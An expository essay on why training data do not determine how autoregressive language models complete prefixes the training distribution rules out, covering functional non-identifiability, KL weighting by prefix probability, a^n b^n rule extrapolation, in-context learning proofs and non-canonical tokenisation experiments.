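# How language models complete prefixes that their training data rule out, and what this means for systematic generalisation

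## Next-token prediction and systematic generalisation: the background

A language model is a probability distribution over text. Most models now in use, including those behind chatbots, are autoregressive. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) defines an autoregressive model as one that, given a prefix (the text so far), assigns each item in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model generates text by picking an item, adding it to the prefix and repeating.

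A language model trained to predict the next token will continue any prefix, even one that could never occur in the text it learned from. The training data do not determine how it continues such a prefix, so two models that predict ordinary text equally well can continue it differently.

People who know the parts of a sentence and the rules for joining them can handle combinations they have never met. Critics have long doubted that neural networks can do this reliably. Any test of this ability has to use combinations that are missing from the training data, and the data don't determine what the model does with those combinations.

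### Tokens, prefixes and the chain rule

A token is the unit in which a model reads and writes. It may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and in small experiments it is often a single letter. A special end-of-sequence token marks where a text stops. The completion is whatever the model produces after a prefix, up to that token. A prompt is a prefix that a user or tester supplies.

By the chain rule, the probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, each conditioned on the preceding tokens. The lecture notes *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) use the text "The best" as an example. "The" has probability 0.04 as the first token, "best" has probability 0.13 after "The", and end-of-sequence has probability 0.22 after "The best". The three-token sequence therefore has probability 0.04 × 0.13 × 0.22 = 0.001144.

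Next-token probabilities can be calculated from the probabilities of whole texts. The probability of a prefix is the total probability of all the texts that begin with it. The probability of a token after a prefix is the probability of the prefix with that token added, divided by the probability of the prefix alone. This is undefined when the prefix has probability zero. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* lets the next-token probabilities after such a prefix be "arbitrarily defined", since no choice of them can raise the probability of the whole string above zero. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) instead adopts the convention that the text ends with probability 1 after such a prefix. Trained networks follow no such convention, so how they continue a zero-probability prefix is an empirical question.

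### Why no token gets probability zero

A network does not look its probabilities up in a list. It computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, which can be any real number, and then converts the scores into probabilities with a function called the softmax:

q(token i | prefix) = exp(score i) / (sum of exp(score j) over all tokens j)

If a vocabulary has three tokens with scores 2, 0 and −1, the exponentials are about 7.39, 1 and 0.37. These add up to 8.76, so the softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. If the last score drops to −10, that token's probability falls to about five in a million, but not to zero, because the exponential of a finite number is always positive. *Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (2024) uses this to prove that every token in the vocabulary receives positive probability. Only a score of minus infinity would give an exact zero. Some alternatives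 to the softmax, such as sparsemax, can output zeros, but the softmax remains the usual choice.

A softmax model gives every possible next token a positive probability. The probability of a string is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so every finite string has a positive probability, even gibberish. Text-generation software often sets the smallest token probabilities to zero before picking a token, which is called truncation sampling. This changes which tokens can be sampled but doesn't change the model.

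Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, show what can go wrong when improbable words are not removed before sampling. They used a 5-gram model, which predicts a word by counting what followed the previous four words in its training text, and mixed a uniform distribution into its predictions so that any word could appear anywhere. The output read sensibly until the model drew a word that the counts ruled out. The model then had no counts for the preceding words, so it drew from the uniform distribution alone and produced nonsense. A model can therefore generate an impossible prefix without a tester supplying one. A neural network can use more than counts, because it represents words by shared features. Hewitt and colleagues point out that it can learn, for example, that "home" may appear where "house" has appeared.

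### The language a^n b^n

Nobody can list the possible texts of English, so it is hard to say for certain that an English prefix has probability zero. Formal languages, which are sets of strings with explicit membership rules, avoid the difficulty. The running example is the language a^n b^n: some number of a's, at least one, followed by the same number of b's. Its shortest members are "ab", "aabb" and "aaabbb". Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, trained networks on it, as did Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*. Both groups describe it as the intersection of two rules:

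- R1: the number of a's equals the number of b's.
- R2: no a comes after a b.

A non-empty string belongs to the language if it obeys both. "abab" obeys R1 and breaks R2, while "aab" obeys R2 and breaks R1.

A training distribution also needs probabilities. Suppose we generate each string by writing an a, then tossing a coin and adding another a for every head. At the first tail, we switch to b's and write as many b's as there are a's. Then "ab" has probability 1/2, "aabb" has 1/4, "aaabbb" has 1/8, and so on. Call this training distribution p, and call a model that learns from it q. The support of a distribution is the set of sequences to which it gives probability above zero. The support of p is the language itself. Because of the softmax, the support of q is every finite string of a's and b's.

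The prefix "aab" is not a member of the language, but adding a b gives "aabb", which is. Since "aabb" is the only member that starts with "aab", the prefix has probability 1/4 under p. The prefix "aba" has probability zero because it already contains an a after a b, and adding more tokens cannot turn it into a member of the language.

R1, however, can still be satisfied, since adding one b turns "aba" into "abab", which has two of each letter. Mészáros and colleagues use a longer example, "bbaab", which violates R2 however it is continued but satisfies R1 once an a is added. A prefix is in-distribution if it can occur under the training distribution, like "aab", and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it has zero or negligible probability under it, like "aba".

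### Log loss and KL divergence

Training adjusts a network's parameters to lower its log loss. For a single token this is −log q(token | prefix), the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. With logarithms to base 2, the loss is measured in bits. A token given probability 1 has a loss of 0 bits, one given 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, and one given 1/4 has a loss of 2 bits. The loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero, and a single token given probability 0 would make the model's total loss infinite if that token came next. Training therefore favours models that leave a little probability on nearly every token.

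Training loss is the average log loss on the training texts, and test loss is the same average on new texts from the same distribution. A model with low test loss has learned something about the distribution rather than only memorising its sample. Reizinger and colleagues call this statistical generalisation and argue that large language models already achieve it to a large extent.

Even a perfect model has some loss, because the text itself contains chance. In the coin-tossing version of a^n b^n an average string takes two tosses, so no model can average below 2 bits per string. What a model loses beyond the unavoidable part is its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p. At a single prefix the formula is

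KL(p ‖ q) = sum over tokens of p(token) × log [ p(token) / q(token) ]

where a token with p = 0 contributes nothing. Take the prefix "aa". The coin makes a and b equally likely to come next, and the string can't end there. Suppose the model is slightly off:

| Next token after "aa" | p | q | Log loss if it comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.32 bits |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 bit |
| end-of-sequence | 0 | 0.1 | 3.32 bits |

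The model's average log loss is 0.5 × 1.32 + 0.5 × 1.00 = 1.16 bits. Predicting with p itself would give a loss of 1 bit, so the KL divergence is 0.16 bits. The last row doesn't contribute to the average because the string never ends at that point. The 0.1 on end-of-sequence raises the loss only because it leaves less probability for a. If that 0.1 went back to a, the divergence at this prefix would be zero.

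So the log loss penalises mistakes after "aa", because p produces text there and the probabilities have to add up to 1. But p never produces the prefix "aba", so that prefix never enters the average and the loss does not constrain how the model completes it.

### Compositional and systematic generalisation

Someone who understands "the octopus ate the fish" also understands "the fish ate the octopus", even though they have probably never heard it before. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, a survey by Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), opens with this pair. Compositional generalisation is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Systematic generalisation also requires the same rules to govern all the combinations, regardless of which ones were in the training data. A learner that could swap the octopus and the fish but not a crab and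 a shrimp would show some compositional generalisation but little systematic generalisation.

The idea goes back to Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that human abilities come in such bundles because human thought has structured representations, and that a network without them would be very unlikely to show the same pattern. Their claim was about what goes on inside a system. Vegner and colleagues complain, fairly, that modern benchmarks mostly test something else, since a benchmark records only a system's output. A model's completion of a prefix is also output, so evidence about its inner workings has to come from elsewhere.

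How demanding a test of systematic generalisation is depends on what the training data left out. Robert Hadley (1994) distinguished three levels of systematicity. A system has weak systematicity if it can handle new sentences in which each word keeps a grammatical position it had in training. The middle level extends this to sentences with embedded clauses. Strong systematicity requires the system to handle words in new positions, such as "octopus" as the object of a verb when it appeared only as a subject in training. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025), in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*, regard weak systematicity as essentially in-distribution. They also distinguish compositional behaviour, which means getting the whole right whenever the parts are right, from compositional generalisation, which can't be assessed without knowing what the model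 was trained on. That seems right, and it is a reason to work with small artificial languages, where the training distribution is known exactly.

Researchers use "systematicity" and "compositionality" in different ways. *A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* (2022) treats them as near-synonyms in work on language. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) treats systematicity as one of several testable properties of compositionality, and *A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (2024) likewise counts it as one measure. Reizinger and colleagues call it compositional to understand "black cat" from "black" and "cat", and systematic to chain rules together. For example, if Nat is Betty's granddaughter, Greg is Nat's sibling, and Flo is Greg's sister, then Flo is also Betty's granddaughter. Wold and colleagues attribute the confusion to researchers loosening the formal definitions to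 suit the problem at hand.

*A Short Survey of Systematic Generalization* classes systematic generalisation as an out-of-distribution problem, in which test items can have probability zero under the training distribution. Benchmarks such as SCAN, in which models translate short commands into sequences of actions, deliberately create such items by withholding combinations from training. A training distribution that excludes the sentence about the eaten octopus gives it probability zero, just as p does for "aba", even though "aba" breaks a rule of its language and the octopus sentence breaks no rule of English.

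### Inductive bias

In machine learning, inductive bias is whatever makes a learning method prefer one solution over others that fit the data equally well. For example, many people asked to continue the sequence 1, 2, 4 will say 8, because the numbers double. But 7 fits just as well if the steps grow by one each time, so the preference for 8 must come from something other than the three numbers.

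The bias can come from the network's architecture, the training algorithm or the starting values of the parameters. Designers sometimes build it in deliberately. For example, Wold and colleagues test a network that pools its representation of each verb with those of the other verbs, so that it treats them all alike from the outset. A standard Transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, has nothing so specific built in, so researchers have to infer its bias from its behaviour. Reizinger and colleagues liken inductive bias to a prior distribution over models, because many models reach the same lowest loss and training arrives at some of them more often than others.

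A preference is weaker than a limit on what a network can represent. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) makes this point about compositional and systematic behaviour, which neural networks can provably produce, although it does not arise straightforwardly.

A model that has reached the minimal test loss on a^n b^n adds a b after "aab" and stops. After "aba", the softmax still gives a, b and end-of-sequence some probability each. The model might add one b and stop, which would preserve R1, or stop at once, or write b's until it reaches the maximum length. All of these are compatible with the same minimal test loss, which leaves open what a model does after "aba" and why.

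## Why the training data do not determine these completions

The KL divergence between a training distribution and a model is a sum of the model's errors at each prefix, weighted by how often the training distribution produces that prefix. An error after a prefix that the distribution never produces therefore has zero weight.

### How much each prefix counts

For whole strings, the divergence is

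KL(p ‖ q) = sum over strings x of p(x) × log [ p(x) / q(x) ]

By the chain rule, p(x) and q(x) are products of next-token probabilities, and the log of a ratio of products is a sum of logs. For the string "ab" this gives three terms, one for each token:

log [ p(ab) / q(ab) ] = log [ p(a | start) / q(a | start) ] + log [ p(b | a) / q(b | a) ] + log [ p(end | ab) / q(end | ab) ]

Different strings share prefixes. In the language a^n b^n, "aabb" and every longer member begin with "aa", so each of them contributes a term for the token that follows "aa". These strings have a total probability of p(aa), which is 1/2 in the coin-tossing version of the language. Among them, the next token is a or b with exactly the probabilities that p gives after "aa". If we collect their terms, we therefore get p(aa) times the divergence at "aa". Doing the same for every prefix gives

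KL(p ‖ q) = sum over prefixes s of p(s) × KL( p(next token | s) ‖ q(next token | s) )

The slightly wrong model in the earlier example had a divergence of 0.16 bits at "aa". Since only half of all strings begin with "aa", that mistake adds 0.08 bits to the divergence per string. An error of the same size costs less at a rarer prefix:

| Prefix | Probability under p | Cost per string of a 0.16-bit error there |
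|---|---|---|
| aa | 1/2 | 0.08 bits |
| aab | 1/4 | 0.04 bits |
| aaaaa | 1/16 | 0.01 bits |
| ten a's | 1/512 | 0.0003 bits |
| aba | 0 | nothing, whatever the model does |

In the last row, the next-token distribution of p after "aba" is undefined, so its term in the formula appears to be zero times an undefined quantity. This term never arises in the original sum over strings, because strings of probability zero contribute nothing to that sum and no string of positive probability begins with "aba".

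Real training uses a finite sample, where the weight of a prefix is the share of strings that begin with it. For "aba" that share is zero, however large the sample. More data therefore improves the estimate of what follows "aa" but gives no information about what follows "aba". A held-out test set gives none either, because its strings also come from p.

The training data rule out most prefixes. In the language a^n b^n, for example, a valid prefix is a run of a's followed by at most as many b's. Only five of the 256 eight-letter strings of a's and b's fit this description. The other 251 never begin a training string, so the training loss does not depend on how a model completes them.

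Training does change what a network predicts after "aba", because the network uses the same parameters for every prefix. But this change is a by-product of fitting other prefixes, and no term in the loss measures the predictions after "aba".

### Two models of two bits

Mészáros and colleagues give an example small enough to check by hand. A text consists of two binary digits, and under the training distribution the first is always 1. They leave the probabilities of the second digit open, so suppose it is 0 with probability 0.3 and 1 with probability 0.7. Here are two models, each written as a list of next-token probabilities:

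| | q1 | q2 |
|---|---|---|
| First digit is 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Second digit is 0, after a 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Second digit is 0, after a 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both models give "10" probability 0.3 and "11" probability 0.7. The string "00" has probability 0 × 1 = 0 under q1 and 0 × 0 = 0 under q2, and "01" also has probability zero under both. Both models therefore give every string the same probability as p does, so their KL divergence from p is zero. Yet if a tester supplies 0 as the first digit, q1 always continues with 0 and q2 always continues with 1.

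We can multiply next-token probabilities to get the probability of any whole text, so a list of them determines the joint distribution. Recovering the next-token probabilities from the joint distribution requires division, and after a first digit of 0 the division is 0/0. Any number between 0 and 1 would fit in the last row of the table, so infinitely many models share this joint distribution. This is why Mészáros and colleagues describe the mapping from lists of conditional probabilities to joint distributions as many-to-one. Lists that share a joint distribution differ only after zero-probability prefixes. Mészáros and colleagues use such prefixes to test rule extrapolation, which means obeying one rule of the training language when completing a prefix that has already broken another.

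### Functional non-identifiability

In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if the distribution that generates the data determines it uniquely, so that unlimited data would be enough to find it. Reizinger and colleagues apply the idea to autoregressive models, which they define as collections of conditional distributions, one for the token at each position in a text, given the tokens before it. They call a model functionally non-identifiable when the joint distributions that these conditionals define do not determine the conditionals uniquely. The conditionals are guaranteed to be unique only if every finite prefix has positive probability. Any property that depends only on completions of zero-probability prefixes is therefore non-identifiable. One such property is whether a model preserves R1 (equal numbers of a's and b's) when it completes "aba".

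The word "functionally" distinguishes this problem from what Reizinger and colleagues call parameter non-identifiability, where two networks have different parameters but compute the same function. For example, one network may be a copy of the other with two internal units swapped. The two networks complete every prompt in the same way, although the difference in parameters can matter if someone trains them further. The two-bit models q1 and q2, by contrast, give opposite answers to the same prompt.

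Reizinger and colleagues say that the mathematics is well known and that they aim to draw out its practical implications, mainly for what we can learn from low test loss. Learning theory has mostly studied statistical generalisation. They argue that researchers should now study large language models in the "saturation regime", a term from earlier work for when a model has reached the lowest possible test loss and other models with the same loss behave differently. In their experiments, networks with the same minimal test loss differed widely in how they completed impossible prefixes.

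This also means that we cannot infer how a well-trained model behaves on every prompt from what the best possible predictor of the training text would do. A proof about the best predictor of p covers only the prefixes that p can produce. This matters for explanations of in-context learning, the ability of a language model to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. On a popular account, the training text is a mixture of sources, so the best predictor uses Bayes' rule to infer which source the prompt comes from and continues accordingly. *Implicit Bayesian Inference Is an Insufficient Explanation of Language Model Behaviour* accepts that this strategy is optimal in-distribution, but argues that pretraining only weakly constrains behaviour on OOD prompts, so nothing guarantees that a model remains Bayesian there.

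*A Research Question*, a short research note, gives an example. Suppose every training sequence comes from one of two sources, one that produces a certain token two thirds of the time and one that produces it a third of the time. The model is then given a long sequence in which the token makes up half. It might continue according to Bayes' rule, do better than that, or produce garbage. The note calls the completion underdetermined, which is a little loose. The prompt has a tiny but nonzero probability under the training distribution p, so p does define a completion, but the loss gives that completion very little weight. Reizinger and colleagues call the corresponding property epsilon-non-identifiability.

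After an impossible prefix, the data do not even determine whether the completion ends. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) studies models whose probability "leaks" onto infinite sequences, so that the probabilities of all finite strings add up to less than 1. The paper treats these cases as pathological, but it is easy to construct one after "aba". Suppose the model stops there with probability 1/4 and, if it has not already stopped, stops after one more token with probability 1/9, after another with probability 1/16, and so on. Its chance of never stopping is 3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × …, which equals 1/2. If the model matches p after every possible prefix, its KL divergence from p is still zero.

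### Conditional probability given an impossible event

The same gap has a longer history in probability theory, where the usual formula for the probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B), provided that P(B) > 0

Kolmogorov's axioms of 1933 made this the orthodox account. Hájek (2003) calls it the ratio analysis, and stresses that it is an analysis of a concept people already had, so it can be inadequate. Suppose we draw a number uniformly at random from between 0 and 1. The probability that it is exactly 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 is zero. If we then learn that it is one of those three, it seems natural to say that it is below 0.75 with probability 2/3, but the formula gives 0/0.

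Hájek argues for taking conditional probability as fundamental instead. Karl Popper and Alfréd Rényi had both built theories of this kind by the 1950s, in which the unconditional probability of A is its probability given something certain. Easwaran explains in *Conditional Probabilities* that, on this view, the ratio formula at best happens to agree with conditional probability and at worst gets it wrong. The multiplication rule, P(A and B) = P(A | B) × P(B), still holds. When P(B) is zero, it becomes 0 = P(A | B) × 0, which is true for any value of P(A | B).

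An autoregressive model takes conditional probabilities as basic, as Popper and Rényi recommend. It defines next-token probabilities for all prefixes, including impossible ones, and the probability of a string is the product of these. For example, the two-bit model q1 has a definite probability of writing 0 after a 0, even though it never writes a 0 first. But theories like Popper's also allow many other kinds of conditions, such as "the string contains more b's than a's", while an autoregressive model directly conditions only on prefixes.

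Treating conditional probability as fundamental makes the probability of b after "aba" meaningful, but doesn't determine its value. With the three numbers, the answer of 2/3 comes from treating them alike, and there is no similar symmetry after "aba". Mészáros and colleagues imagine training text generated by an autoregressive model. That model would have its own way of continuing "aba", but none of the text it generated would show how.

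Émile Borel's puzzle about the sphere shows a problem with approximating the impossible event by possible ones and seeing what happens as the approximation improves. If we pick a point at random on a globe, with equal areas equally likely, and it lies on the great circle formed by two opposite meridians, where on the circle is it likely to be?

- If we approximate the circle by a thin band of constant width, every part of the circle is equally likely.
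- If we approximate it by two thin wedges, each between neighbouring lines of longitude, the point is more likely to be near the equator. The wedges narrow towards the poles, and at 60 degrees north they are half as wide as at the equator.

Both approximations shrink to the same circle, but the two answers remain different. So the conditional distribution depends on how we approximate the event, and the event alone doesn't determine which approximation to use.

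### Does the softmax close the gap?

An obvious objection is that functional non-identifiability seems to affect only models that nobody uses. The two-bit models give the first digit 0 a probability of exactly zero, which a softmax never does. Under a softmax model q, the prefix "aba" has positive probability, so dividing q's probability of the longer prefix "abab" by its probability of "aba" gives the probability that b comes next. The joint distribution of q therefore determines all its conditionals. Reizinger and colleagues themselves say that autoregressive distributions are identifiable when every sequence has positive probability.

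The joint distribution of q determines how q completes "aba", and anyone who can run the model can find out by prompting it. But I think the training data don't determine this completion, because they come from p, and the joint distribution of p is compatible with different completions by q. Suppose we change the two-bit example so that a softmax could produce it, and both models give a first digit of 0 a probability of 0.001. After that 0, model A continues with another 0 in 99% of cases, while model B continues with a 1 in 99% of cases.

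| String | p | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.2997 | 0.2997 |
| 11 | 0.7 | 0.6993 | 0.6993 |
| 00 | 0 | 0.00099 | 0.00001 |
| 01 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.00099 |

The joint distributions now differ, as the objection requires. But the KL divergence from p uses only the first two rows, where the models agree, so it is log2(1/0.999), or about 0.0014 bits, for both. We can bring both models closer to p by lowering the probability that the first digit is 0 to one in a million. The divergence then falls to about 0.0000014 bits, but the models can still complete a first digit of 0 in opposite ways 99% of the time.

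The same construction works for any language. Let r be a distribution that gives every finite string positive probability, and mix a small share δ of it into p:

q = (1 − δ) × p + δ × r

The KL divergence of q from p is at most log [ 1 / (1 − δ) ], because q gives every string at least (1 − δ) times its probability under p. This bound is about 0.0145 bits when δ is 0.01, and it goes to zero as δ does. When we condition on "aba", the first part of the mixture contributes nothing, because p never produces that prefix. All the probability comes from r, and δ cancels when we divide, so q completes "aba" exactly as r does, however small δ is. Depending on r, q might usually add one b and stop, or usually stop at once.

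As δ shrinks, every such q approaches the same p, but q's completion of "aba" still depends on which r we mixed in, as in Borel's puzzle. The uniform noise in Hewitt, Manning and Liang's 5-gram model had much the same role as r.

A softmax can express any of these mixtures, because it can produce any set of next-token probabilities that are all positive. A network of a given size may still be unable to compute the right scores at every prefix, and training may not lead to one that can. Common training methods also add terms to the log loss, such as weight decay, which favours small parameters. These terms can determine which of two models training selects when both predict the training text equally well, but that selection is then due to the training method, not the text.

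## Impossible, improbable and merely unseen prefixes

The prefix "aba" is missing from the training data because the training distribution p cannot produce it. A prefix can also be missing because p produces it very rarely, or because it happened not to appear in the sample. You can't tell these cases apart by searching the training data, but they have different consequences for the model.

### Three reasons for a gap in the data

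In the coin-tossing version of a^n b^n, a string begins with at least m a's with probability 1/2^(m−1). Suppose we train a model on 1,000 strings and test it on another 100,000.

| Prefix | Probability under p | Expected number in the training set | Expected number in the test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| twelve a's | 1 in 2,048 | 0.5 | 49 |
| forty a's | 1 in 550 billion | 0.000000002 | 0.0000002 |
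| aba | 0 | 0 | 0 |

There is a 61% chance that no training string begins with twelve a's, in which case the prefix is merely unseen. About 49 test strings begin with it, so a model that completes it badly has a higher test loss. Whether a model completes such prefixes well is an ordinary question of statistical generalisation.

Forty a's is an improbable prefix. The distribution p defines what follows it (an a or a b, with equal probability), and unlimited training data would eventually include it. In practice neither the training set nor the test set will contain it, so an error in predicting what follows has no measurable effect on the loss. The prefix "aba" is impossible under p, so even unlimited data would not show what should follow it.

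In natural language, almost every long prompt is unseen. If about ten tokens are reasonable at each step, a particular 100-token prompt has a probability of around 1 in 10^100, while a large training collection contains about 10^13 tokens. Absence from the training data can't be enough to make a prefix impossible, because nearly all long prompts would then be impossible. A test set also consists mostly of long passages that are not in the training data, and the test loss measures how well the model predicts them.

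The probability of a single prefix is therefore a poor guide to whether the loss constrains its completion. If every training and test string records 100 fair coin tosses, any particular opening run of 50 tosses has a probability of about 1 in 10^15, so nearly every test string begins with a run that was not in the training set. Mispredicting after one such run would barely change a model's test loss, but mispredicting after all of them would make it very high, because they begin nearly all the test strings.

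The importance of a model's errors depends on the total probability of the prefixes where it makes them. A kind of prefix is negligible if all the prefixes of that kind together have a tiny probability. Paragraphs with every word spelled backwards are probably negligible, but ordinary English paragraphs are not, even though each one is extremely rare.

### Does natural text rule anything out?

Nobody has a grammar for everything that people write. The web contains typing errors, jokes, corrupted files, random passwords and linguists' examples of ungrammatical sentences, so it is hard to name a string that could never occur there. If every string has a positive probability in natural text, then p defines a distribution over completions for every prefix, and only one autoregressive model matches p exactly. Functional non-identifiability would then occur only in toy languages.

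Reizinger and colleagues accept much of this. They say it is more realistic to assume that some prompts have a vanishingly small probability than that they have zero probability. But they reply that real models never match p exactly, and that a model can be extremely close to p and still behave quite differently after improbable prompts. They call a property of p ε-non-identifiable if some distribution q satisfies KL(p ‖ q) ≤ ε but lacks the property.

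This definition is easy to satisfy. If p gives some string a probability of exactly 0.5, there are models as close to p as we like that give it slightly more, so "gives this string a probability of exactly 0.5" is ε-non-identifiable too, although losing that property has no practical importance. The definition is more interesting when the property matters in practice and the nearby model lacks it completely. Reizinger and colleagues argue that in-context learning is such a property.

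### In-context learning as inference about the source

Their argument starts from a model of in-context learning that Xie, Liang and colleagues proposed in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). In this model, each training document has a hidden "concept", which is roughly its topic and format. Short biographies, for example, tend to give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. The concept sets the probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between unobserved states and emits a token from each. The training distribution is a mixture of these processes, one for each concept.

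A prompt consists of n solved examples of the same concept, such as "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by an unfinished one, "Marie Curie was". A delimiter, such as a line break, separates the examples. The whole prompt is improbable under p because, after stating someone's nationality, a biography usually goes on to their occupation and rarely turns to another person.

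The best predictor of p uses the prompt as evidence about the concept. Suppose each example is typically four times as likely under the right concept as under a rival, and the unnatural jumps between examples distort this ratio by at most a factor of two. The odds in favour of the right concept then at least double with each example, so ten examples multiply them by 1,024 or more. Xie and colleagues prove more generally that if, for every rival concept, the evidence within an example outweighs the error from the jumps, then with enough examples the most likely continuation under p is the correct answer.

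The theorem requires the prompt to be possible under the right concept. Xie and colleagues therefore assume that, under this concept, any hidden state can follow any other and every token can appear. Otherwise the prompt might have probability zero, and Bayes' rule could not select the concept. They also assume that the language model fits p exactly.

### A nearby model that gives the wrong answer

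Reizinger and colleagues drop the assumption of an exact fit. They set out to prove that for any ε above zero and any large enough number of examples n, some model q_n within ε of p gets the answer wrong.

Their construction changes very little. Let a1 be the probability that p gives to the likeliest answer after the prompt, which is the correct one when n is large enough, and let a2 be the probability of the runner-up. The model q_n copies all of p's next-token probabilities except after prompts of this form, where it uses

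q_n(correct answer) = (a1 + a2)/2 − δ/2

q_n(runner-up) = (a1 + a2)/2 + δ/2

for some small positive δ. If a1 is 0.7, a2 is 0.2 and δ is 0.1, the correct answer falls to 0.40 and the runner-up rises to 0.50. The two still add up to 0.9, so the other tokens keep their probabilities. But the likeliest answer is now the wrong one.

The two distributions differ only after prompts of this form, so the weighting of errors by prefix probability gives

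KL(p ‖ q_n) ≤ (largest value of log [ p(answer) / q_n(answer) ]) × (total probability of such prompts)

Reizinger and colleagues bound the logarithm by log [ 2/(1 − δ) ], which is not quite right. The ratio for the correct answer is 2 × a1 / (a1 + a2 − δ), and this exceeds 2/(1 − δ) whenever a2 is smaller than δ × (1 − a1). The printed proof treats a2 = 0 as the extreme case, but with a2 = 0 its bound holds only if a1 is 1. When the answer can be any token in the vocabulary and a1 is below 1, a2 can't be exactly zero, because other tokens must share the remaining probability, but it can easily be close to zero. Suppose a1 is 0.5, a thousand other tokens share the rest equally, and δ is 0.1. Then a2 is 0.0005 and the ratio is about 2.50, above the printed limit of about 2.22.

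We can repair the proof by limiting δ to at most half of a1. The correct answer then keeps at least a quarter of its original probability, so the ratio is at most 4 and its logarithm at most 2 bits. This limit also fixes the end of the proof, where δ can be as large as a1 + a2. At that value, the correct answer would have probability zero and the divergence would be infinite.

The remaining step is to show that prompts of this form are rare. In a prompt with n solved examples, the hidden process has to move to a delimiter state n times, at exactly the right positions. Under the assumptions, the chance of moving to a delimiter state is below some number c less than 1, so the total probability of such prompts is at most c^n. The assumption covers every concept except the prompt's own, which the proof leaves out because a single concept has zero probability in a continuous range. That reasoning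 fails for a finite list of concepts, but the assumptions of Xie and colleagues still guarantee a suitable c. Under the prompt's concept, any state can follow any other with at least some fixed probability, so a move to a delimiter can't be certain.

With c = 0.5 and n = 20, prompts of this form have a total probability of at most 1 in 1,048,576. The divergence is therefore at most 2 × 0.5^20, or about 0.0000019 bits. A test set of 100,000 documents would have at least a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. If it contained none, p and q_n would have exactly the same loss on it.

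The model q_n could also favour the wrong answer much more strongly. If it moved 99.9% of the correct answer's probability to the runner-up, the logarithm would be about 10 bits and the divergence would still be below 0.00001 bits. We can also make the original change for every n from 20 upwards in a single model. The total divergence is then at most 2 × (0.5^20 + 0.5^21 + …), which is about 0.0000038 bits.

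But the result depends heavily on c. With c = 0.9 and n = 20, the bound is 0.24 bits, which a test could easily detect, and it takes 132 examples to reduce it to the earlier level. Real text contains quizzes, glossaries and tables, in which one solved example follows another. If such documents are common, the loss constrains in-context learning more than the calculation with c = 0.5 suggests.

The proposition shows that a low loss does not guarantee in-context learning. The model q_n is an artificial construction, and the proof doesn't establish that training is likely to produce a model like it. Reizinger and colleagues conclude that inductive biases must help to explain why language models learn in context.

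Experiments by Xie and colleagues give some evidence that a trained network's loss does not always predict how well it learns in context. They generated about ten million tokens from a mixture of five concepts and trained several networks on them. The next table gives the results for a vocabulary of 50 tokens and prompts with 64 examples of ten tokens each. The LSTM is an older kind of network that reads a text one token at a time and updates an internal memory.

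| Network | Validation loss | In-context accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 4 layers | 1.50 | 60.2% ± 5.7 |
| Transformer, 12 layers | 1.33 | 81.2% ± 7.1 |
| Transformer, 16 layers | 1.33 | 84.7% ± 3.4 |
| LSTM | 1.35 | 95.8% ± 1.1 |

Xie and colleagues emphasise that the 16-layer Transformer beats the 12-layer one at the same loss, but the uncertainty ranges overlap. The LSTM is a better example of how loss alone doesn't determine accuracy. Its loss is slightly worse than that of the two larger Transformers, but its accuracy is at least 11 percentage points higher. Xie and colleagues suggest that this may be because LSTMs resemble hidden Markov models, which would be an inductive bias of the architecture. With a vocabulary of 150 tokens, however, the LSTM and the two larger Transformers all score between 98% and 99.2%.

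### Token sequences that no tokeniser produces

Even if any string of letters could appear in natural text, some prefixes have probability exactly zero in a large language model's training distribution. These models train on tokens, and the tokeniser, the program that converts text into tokens, is usually deterministic, so there are token sequences it never produces.

Most tokenisers use byte-pair encoding, which builds a vocabulary by splitting a collection of text into single bytes and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair into a new token. To encode a new text, it splits the text into bytes and applies the same merges in the same order. The same text therefore always yields the same tokens, called its canonical tokenisation.

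There are usually many other ways to spell the text with tokens from the vocabulary. The word "cat" may be a single token, but "c" followed by "at" spells it too, as do the three separate letters. A ten-letter word can be cut into pieces in 512 ways, and each way that uses only pieces in the vocabulary is a valid tokenisation. The tokeniser produces only one of these. The others have probability zero in the training data, however common the word is.

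Zheng, Liu and colleagues (*Broken Tokens?*, 2025) tested what models do with the others. They ran 20 benchmarks on three models that had undergone instruction tuning, which is further training on requests paired with good responses. In one condition they chose a tokenisation at random from those that cut the text more finely than the canonical one. In another they gave each character its own token. The table shows how much of its normal score each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

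| Model | Random tokenisation | One token per character |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 87.7% | 79.4% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 73.1% | 62.0% |

These percentages make the weaker models look better than they are, because a model that guesses still gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo 2 fell from 77.0% to 39.6% with random tokenisation. It kept about half its score, but only 28% of its margin over guessing. Qwen 2.5 fell only from 86.4% to 84.6% on the same questions, even though prompts tokenised this way could not have occurred in its training data.

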